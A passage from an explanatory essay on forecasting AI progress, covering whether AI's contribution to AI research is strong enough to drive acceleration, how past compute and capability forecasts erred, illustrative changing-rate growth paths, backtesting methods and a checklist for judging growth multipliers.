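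Epoch AI examined code written for Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Contributors merged very-high-effort code on about 2 per cent of working days in the second quarter of 2025 and about 8 per cent a year later. This suggests a real gain in output, although only for one software project.

Cunningham and colleagues use a simple calculation to test whether the feedback is already strong enough to sustain itself. The product of three numbers has to exceed 1:

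returns to research × gain in research effort per ECI point × ECI points gained from efficiency

They set the returns at 1 because efficiency and research inputs have both grown about 3× a year. Their third number, 6.5, corresponds to about 15 ECI points for each tenfold gain in efficiency, so one more ECI point would have to raise research effort by 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15 per cent.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each one-point gain in capability has recently raised productivity by no more than about 9 per cent, below the threshold of 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic staff surveyed about Mythos Preview thought that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 4^(1/16) = 1.09 per point. Reaching the threshold would have taken roughly a ninefold gain (1.15¹⁶). Technical workers surveyed by METR reported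 gains of only 1.4–2×, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. They therefore conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough, but that it appears to be strengthening.

The threshold is uncertain. It would fall to about 8 per cent with Ho and Whitfill's returns of 1.89 for language models, and a true fourfold gain would then just pass it. The threshold would rise to about 29 per cent with 8 ECI points per tenfold increase in compute, as in the Llama 3.1 family. In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

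Tadepalli's later paper is compatible with this result. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI now contributes enough to sustain an acceleration, while Tadepalli asks whether recent growth rates would eventually produce one if they reflect lasting returns. The feedback could be too weak today but become strong enough as AI takes over more tasks.

In an August 2025 survey, the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance that growth in effective compute would become three times as fast by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8 per cent. On a logarithmic scale, tripling a growth rate of 10× a year makes it 1,000× a year. The forecasts predate most of the evidence from 2026.

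## Building and testing a forecast whose rate changes

A forecaster who lets the growth rate change has to decide when it will change and by how much. Earlier forecasts give some idea of how wrong those decisions can be. To compare errors made over different periods, divide the growth that occurred by the growth forecast, both in logarithms:

pace = ln g_actual ÷ ln g_forecast

At a pace of 0.5, the quantity takes two years to grow as much as the forecaster expected it to grow in one. A pace above 1 means the forecast was too low.

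### How earlier growth rates fared

OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, the 2018 analysis also known as *AI and Compute*, found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown 11.5× a year. Over eight years, a forecast using that rate would overshoot growth of 5× a year by a factor of nearly 800. OpenAI also described the trend as roughly tenfold a year, which would reduce the overshoot to a factor of 256.

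If the 2018 growth rate had continued from GPT-3 in May 2020, the largest training run of July 2025 would have used about 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Grok 4 used about 5 × 10²⁶, so that projection is roughly 150 times too high.

OpenAI had warned that past trends could not show how long this one would last, and its own cost figures suggested that it would end early. It estimated that the hardware for the largest runs cost single-digit millions of dollars and that the world's hardware budget was $1 trillion a year. If the hardware cost $5 million and compute per dollar grew 1.4× a year, spending would have had to grow 8.2× a year to sustain the trend, and would have reached $1 trillion in under six years.

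The same data also show a large increase in the growth rate. From 1959 to 2012, training compute doubled about every two years. A forecaster who extended that rate from 2012 would have expected roughly sixfold growth over a period when compute grew 300,000-fold.

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model underestimated how fast effective compute would grow. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, she expected growth of 3.6× a year, while a later calculation with Epoch AI's numbers gave 10.7×. Over five years, that difference compounds to a factor of about 230. Most of it came from algorithmic efficiency, which she expected to grow about 1.3× a year, compared with 3× in the later calculation.

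Cotra started from Hernandez and Brown's result for image classifiers, a doubling of efficiency every 16 months. She lengthened the doubling time because she expected slower progress on a broad task than on a narrow benchmark that many researchers could target directly. At 1.3× a year, efficiency takes 32 months to double. She acknowledged that this estimate was weak, and wrote that she had spent less time on it than on any other main part of the model.

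The 10.7× is also only partly measured. It draws in part on projections of what companies plan to do, and its efficiency factor of 3× is one of the disputed estimates. But the direction of Cotra's error seems clear, and its effect on the forecast was large. Tom Davidson's updated version of her model gave a median date of 2043 for artificial general intelligence, and using Epoch AI's numbers in it moved the date to 2030.

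Forecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) were further off. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament in 2022 with 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests. One question asked how much developers would spend on compute for the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. Rose Hadshar, working with the institute, inferred annual growth of 6.4 to 11 per cent from the superforecasters' answers and 5.7 to 19.5 per cent from the experts'.

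Epoch AI now estimates that training costs grow 3.5× a year. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that a related quantity, the hardware cost of the leading machines, grew more slowly, doubling every year. At 11 per cent a year, spending would grow 15-fold between 2024 and 2050. At 3.5× a year it would grow that much in 26 months, and at 2× in just under four years.

The tournament rates are averages over 26 years, and spending can't grow 3.5× a year for that long, so the forecasts for 2050 may prove more accurate than they look now. But the forecasts also started low. The superforecasters' median for 2024 was $35 million, while Epoch AI estimated $60 million for 2023. In a companion comparison with Cotra's model, Hadshar called it striking that some of the tournament's forecasts were already inaccurate by 2023.

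One team of forecasters concluded that spending had flattened out because GPT-3 had cost only $4.6 million, while the earlier trend implied at least $200 million by 2021. Others expected cheaper chips or a shortage of text to hold costs down. They were right that the old trend had broken, but they mistook a temporary slowdown for the new long-run rate. When Hadshar put the forecasts into Epoch AI's Direct Approach model, the median date for AI that transforms the economy moved from 2036 to 2052 with the experts' inputs and to 2065 with the superforecasters'. Growth in spending accounted for more of the difference than any other input.

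The same people also underestimated what AI systems would be able to do. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7 per cent to the results that occurred on four AI benchmarks, and experts gave 24.6 per cent. They were too optimistic about green hydrogen and about capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general.

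The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, also revised a growth rate upwards. It first estimated that AI's cyber capability doubled every 8 months (2.8× a year), then shortened the estimate to 4.7 months (5.9× a year). New models then exceeded the revised trend.

*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by the AI Futures Project in which AI research rapidly automates itself, predicted faster progress than occurred. The AI Futures Project later judged that events had moved at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, then raised the figure to about 75 per cent. An event that the scenario predicted in three years would take 4.6 years at the lower pace and 4 years at the higher one.

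Part of the shortfall came from the starting level. The AI Futures Project wrote the scenario before METR published a study in which AI tools slowed programmers down, and it now thinks its estimate of how much AI was speeding up work in early 2025 was too high. By late 2025, the speed-up was about where the scenario had placed it at the start of the year. A single grade for pace can't separate an error in the starting level from an error in the rate, even though a starting level set too high makes every later milestone arrive late by about the same amount, while a rate set too high makes the delay grow the further ahead the forecast goes.

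| Forecast | Yearly growth expected | Later estimate | Pace | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2018 trend, if extended | 11.5× | 5× | 0.66 | Too high |
| Cotra, effective compute, 2020 | 3.6× | 10.7× | 1.9 | Too low |
| XPT, training spending, 2022 | 1.06–1.20× | 3.5× so far | 7–23 | Too low |
| UK AI Security Institute, first cyber estimate | 2.8× | 5.9× | 1.7 | Too low |
| *AI 2027* | Varies | — | 0.65, later 0.75 | Too high |

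These are well-known forecasts, not a random sample, so we can't use them to estimate how often AI forecasts are too low. They do suggest that forecasts commonly overestimate or underestimate the pace by a factor of two.

### Three ten-year paths from the same start

The following example starts with published rates of 5× a year for training compute and 3× a year for algorithmic efficiency. The later rates and the dates of the changes are illustrative.

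If both starting rates stay constant, the ten-year gain in effective compute is:

5¹⁰ × 3¹⁰ = 9.8 million × 59,000 ≈ 6 × 10¹¹

Suppose compute grows 5× a year for two years, 3× for the next three and 1.7× for the last five. Keeping the old rate for the first two years is a reasonable starting assumption because gigawatt-scale data centres take about two years to build, according to Epoch AI, so developers must already have started many of the sites they will use in that time. Epoch AI says growth may then slow towards the growth rate of total chip production, as the largest AI companies run out of room to increase their share of chips.

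Compute then grows by:

5² × 3³ × 1.7⁵ = 25 × 27 × 14.2 ≈ 9,600

Growth in efficiency should slow as well if researchers need compute for experiments. This example assumes that the logarithmic growth rate of efficiency falls in proportion to that of compute, as it eventually does in the model by Whitfill and colleagues. Efficiency starts out growing 3× a year and compute 5×, so the ratio of their logarithmic growth rates is ln 3 ÷ ln 5 = 0.68. Efficiency therefore grows by a factor of g_C^0.68 each year, where g_C is that year's growth factor for compute.

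| Years | Compute, per year | Efficiency, per year | Effective compute, per year | Gain over these years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 5× | 3× | 15× | 225× |
| 3–5 | 3× | 2.12× | 6.35× | 256× |
| 6–10 | 1.7× | 1.44× | 2.44× | 87× |

Multiplying the last column gives a total of about 5 million, or an average of 4.7× a year.

For the third path, compute slows in the same way but AI speeds up research on algorithms. The logarithmic growth of efficiency starts at ln 3 and rises 20 per cent each year. Efficiency therefore grows 3× in the first year, 3^1.2 = 3.7× in the second and 3^5.16 = 290× in the tenth. The ten exponents (1, 1.2, 1.44 and so on) add up to 25.96, so the total is:

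9,600 × 3^25.96 ≈ 2 × 10¹⁶

| | Constant rates | Both rates slow | Compute slows, efficiency speeds up |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 2 years | 225× | 225× | 280× |
| After 5 years | 760,000× | 58,000× | 2.4 million× |
| After 8 years | 2.6 billion× | 840,000× | 2.5 × 10¹¹ |
| After 10 years | 6 × 10¹¹ | 5 million× | 2 × 10¹⁶ |
| Years to a million-fold gain | 5.1 | 8.2 | 4.7 |

After two years, the highest path is 25 per cent above the others, a difference far too small to detect in effective compute. After ten years, it is more than four billion times the lowest. Data that fit a constant rate in the early years are therefore weak evidence that the rate will hold later. As with constant rates, the date when the paths reach a million-fold gain varies much less, by about three and a half years.

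The highest path also depends on an assumption that is easy to miss, namely that efficiency can speed up while compute slows. A more general formula separates the two effects:

log growth of efficiency in year t = ln 3 × (ln g_C ÷ ln 5)^s × (1 + f)^(t − 1)

The parameter s measures how strongly efficiency follows compute, and f is the yearly boost from AI research. With s = 0, slower compute growth has no effect on efficiency, and with s = 1 the effect is fully proportional. All four cases below use the same compute path.

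| | No boost (f = 0) | 20% yearly boost (f = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency ignores compute (s = 0) | 570 million× | 2 × 10¹⁶ |
| Efficiency follows compute (s = 1) | 5 million× | 4.5 billion× |

If experiments need chips, the total is below the constant-rate figure of 6 × 10¹¹ even with the 20 per cent boost. Whether experiments need chips makes more difference in this example when AI research adds a boost, because s changes the total by a factor of about five million with the boost and about 110 without it.

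### Ranges for the rates and the turning points

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, quoted in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, thought Cotra's model was overconfident partly because it used single fixed values for efficiency and compute prices. He would have preferred distributions that change over time. A forecaster can do this with a simulation:

1. Draw a starting rate for compute and one for efficiency from their published intervals, using logarithms so that growth stays positive.
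2. Draw the years in which compute growth slows, leaving some chance that it does not slow within the decade.
3. Draw the slower rates, and values for s and f.
4. Calculate growth for each of the ten years and multiply.
5. Repeat this several thousand times, then report the median and the 10th and 90th percentiles.

Some of the draws should be correlated. Compute and efficiency both depend on funding, so a late turning point should tend to come with high efficiency growth. Drawing them independently would make extreme totals look too rare.

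The turning points deserve at least as much care as the rates. If each slowdown comes a year later on the path where both rates slow, one more year at 15× replaces a year at 2.44×, which raises the ten-year total about sixfold. Setting the yearly factor for effective compute 10 per cent too high for the whole decade raises the total only 2.6-fold.

Very different paths should stay separate in the results. Suppose a forecaster gives the slowing path a probability of 50 per cent, the constant path 30 per cent and the fastest path 20 per cent. Averaging the logarithms of the three gains with these weights gives a gain of about 14 billion. That is about one-fortieth of the gain on the nearest path, so using it as a central estimate would describe a future that the forecaster does not expect.

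For abilities that AI does not yet have, Erdil recommends estimating how hard the task is instead of extrapolating. For forecasts more than a few years ahead, he would not rely even on the present rate of change. He notes that researcher Andrew Ng's 2016 table of important AI abilities left out programming, mathematics and image generation, all of which were prominent by 2025.

Erdil's alternative puts a distribution on the compute needed to discover algorithms as good as the brain's. The upper limit is 10⁴⁵ FLOP, a bound on how much useful computation evolution could have done. Developers have probably used between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰ FLOP so far, and Erdil treats each order of magnitude between that and the limit as equally likely to contain the required amount. He expects cumulative compute to grow about 1,000-fold by 2030. Starting from 10³⁰, that covers 3 of the remaining 15 orders of magnitude,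 which gives a 20 per cent chance. He halves this to 10 per cent to allow for errors in the model, then argues that the true chance is higher because developers can make up for worse algorithms with more training.

Such a wide distribution makes the forecast much less sensitive to the growth rate. If cumulative compute followed the example above, ten years at 5× would cover 7 of the 15 orders of magnitude, giving a probability of 47 per cent. The slowing path would cover 4, giving 27 per cent. The two paths differ a thousandfold in compute but by less than a factor of two in probability. The distribution's weakness is that there is little evidence that every order of magnitude up to 10⁴⁵ is equally likely.

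### Testing on data held back

To test a method, the forecaster picks a past date, estimates the rate from earlier data only, and forecasts the years that followed. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had computing power equivalent to 103,000 H100 chips at the end of 2023, 386,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. Repeating 2024's growth of 3.75× predicts about 1.45 million for the end of 2025, roughly 15 per cent too low. The same method fails for newly sold chips, where growth slowed from 6× in 2023 to 2.5× a year. A forecast that keeps the 6× rate gives 2.4 times the actual figure after one year and nearly 6 times after two.

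One success or failure is weak evidence, so the forecaster should repeat the test from several past dates. If the 80% intervals are well calibrated, about four-fifths of the results should fall inside them. The tests must cover the same length of time as the forecast, because good one-year predictions do not validate a ten-year one. Modern AI has too short a history for many separate ten-year tests, which is a good reason to keep the intervals for long-range forecasts wide.

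The forecaster also needs to check whether a changing rate predicts better than a constant one. A line with a bend always fits past data at least as well as a straight line, since it has more parameters to adjust. In its 2024 analysis of training compute, Epoch AI therefore compared lines using the Bayesian information criterion, which combines closeness of fit with a penalty for extra parameters. It also used cross-validation, repeatedly fitting a line to nine-tenths of the AI models and measuring how well it predicted the remaining tenth. Finally, it required at least ten models on each side of a bend.

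The two checks can disagree. For Google DeepMind's largest models, the criterion clearly favoured a bend in 2018, but the bent line predicted hidden models slightly worse than the straight one (an error of 1.42 against 1.37), so Epoch AI kept a constant 5× a year for the company. For the ten largest models from all developers, excluding the two AlphaGo systems, the bent line did better than the straight one in every resampled dataset, but its prediction error was only slightly lower (0.51 against 0.53).

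For notable models as a whole, a line with a bend beat a straight line in only 42% of resampled datasets. The 90% interval for growth after the bend ran from 3.9× to more than 100,000× a year, because in some samples the bend came so late that only a few months of data followed. Even when a recent change in the growth rate is real, the new rate can be almost unknown.

Cross-validation is also an easier test than forecasting. It holds out models at random, so the line is usually fitted to models released both before and after the held-out one, while a forecaster has only the earlier ones.

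The tournament results are another reason to compare any elaborate method with a simple one. The Forecasting Research Institute found that individual forecasters failed to beat a formula that extended the current trend. Taking the median of their forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but even the median showed no sign of beating the formula. The institute explains this partly by the choice of questions, many of which concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. Over two or three years, a changing-rate model may well do no better than a constant rate. The main reason to use a changing rate is that physical and financial limits rule out some constant-rate projections in later years.

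### Deciding in advance what would change the rate

Without rules set beforehand, a forecaster can dismiss every bad result as noise or treat every surprising model as a new trend. The rules should reflect how much a measurement can reveal. Suppose compute either continues to grow 5× a year or has slowed to 3×, and the forecaster considers both equally likely. The estimates for the old and new models each have a 90 per cent chance of being within a factor of 3 of the truth. If the new estimate falls exactly on the slower path, the probability of a slowdown rises to:

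- 54 per cent after one year
- 64 per cent after two years
- 79 per cent after three years

For a quantity that analysts can measure to within 20 per cent, the odds after one year would be about 200 to 1. Chip sales and data-centre construction are therefore better early signs of a slowdown than the compute of individual models, even though they reflect training only indirectly.

Growth over short periods can still mislead. Epoch AI reports that the total computing power of Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, the AI chips it makes with Google, doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. Doubling every quarter would mean growth of 16× a year. But the number of chips rose by only about 65 per cent. The rest of the increase came from a shift to more powerful chips, which cannot happen every quarter. A rule based on four quarters of data would leave the forecast unchanged.

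The thresholds in these sample rules are illustrative:

| Observation | Change to the forecast |
|---|---|
| No data centre exceeds the equivalent of 3 million H100s by January 2028 | Start the 3× period a year earlier |
| Computing power of newly sold chips grows less than 2× over four quarters | Lower the later compute rates |
| Efficiency at a fixed training size grows more than 2.5× a year for two years | Raise f |
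| Research teams with fewer chips improve algorithms as fast as other teams | Lower s |

Colossus 2, the largest known site today, has the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI. A delay to Meta's planned Hyperion site could therefore trigger the January 2028 rule unless another company builds a comparable site.

The forecaster should also decide beforehand how to count a leading model with no compute estimate. Epoch AI has projected about 30 notable models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. The first was Grok 3, in February 2025. This projection is useful to check, but a low count could mean either that developers trained fewer large models or that they stopped publishing enough for outsiders to estimate the compute.

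The same applies to revised measurements. Forecasters of ECI scores need to specify whether the version from before or after November 2026 will settle the forecast, and forecasters of time horizons should specify the task suite and the starting year.

### A checklist for someone else's multiplier

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* is a good practice case because it restates 10.7× annual growth in effective compute as the claim that AI "got 10.7x better every year".

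1. What is growing? Here it is the effective compute of large training runs, not of all AI chips.
2. Which years does the rate cover? The calculation combines data from 2020 to 2025 with projections of company plans, so part of the 10.7× is itself a forecast.
3. How wide is the interval? The essay gives none. Its compute factor of 3.6× and the original interval for efficiency, 1.8–6.3×, give a range of about 6.5–23× a year, before any uncertainty about compute.
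4. Does anything count twice? The 3.6× already includes higher spending, cheaper chips and longer training runs, and the 3× for efficiency includes better data, so none of these should appear as a separate factor.
5. On what scale does capability rise? The word "better" leaves this open. With the elasticity of 0.454 that Whitfill and colleagues estimated, growth of 10.7× would lengthen the time horizon only 2.9-fold.
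6. How far ahead does the author project it? Over two years, the range of 6.5–23× compounds to about 42–510×, and a constant rate may be good enough. Over ten years, it runs from about 130 million to 36 trillion, and the author should say when the rate is likely to change and what evidence would move that date.
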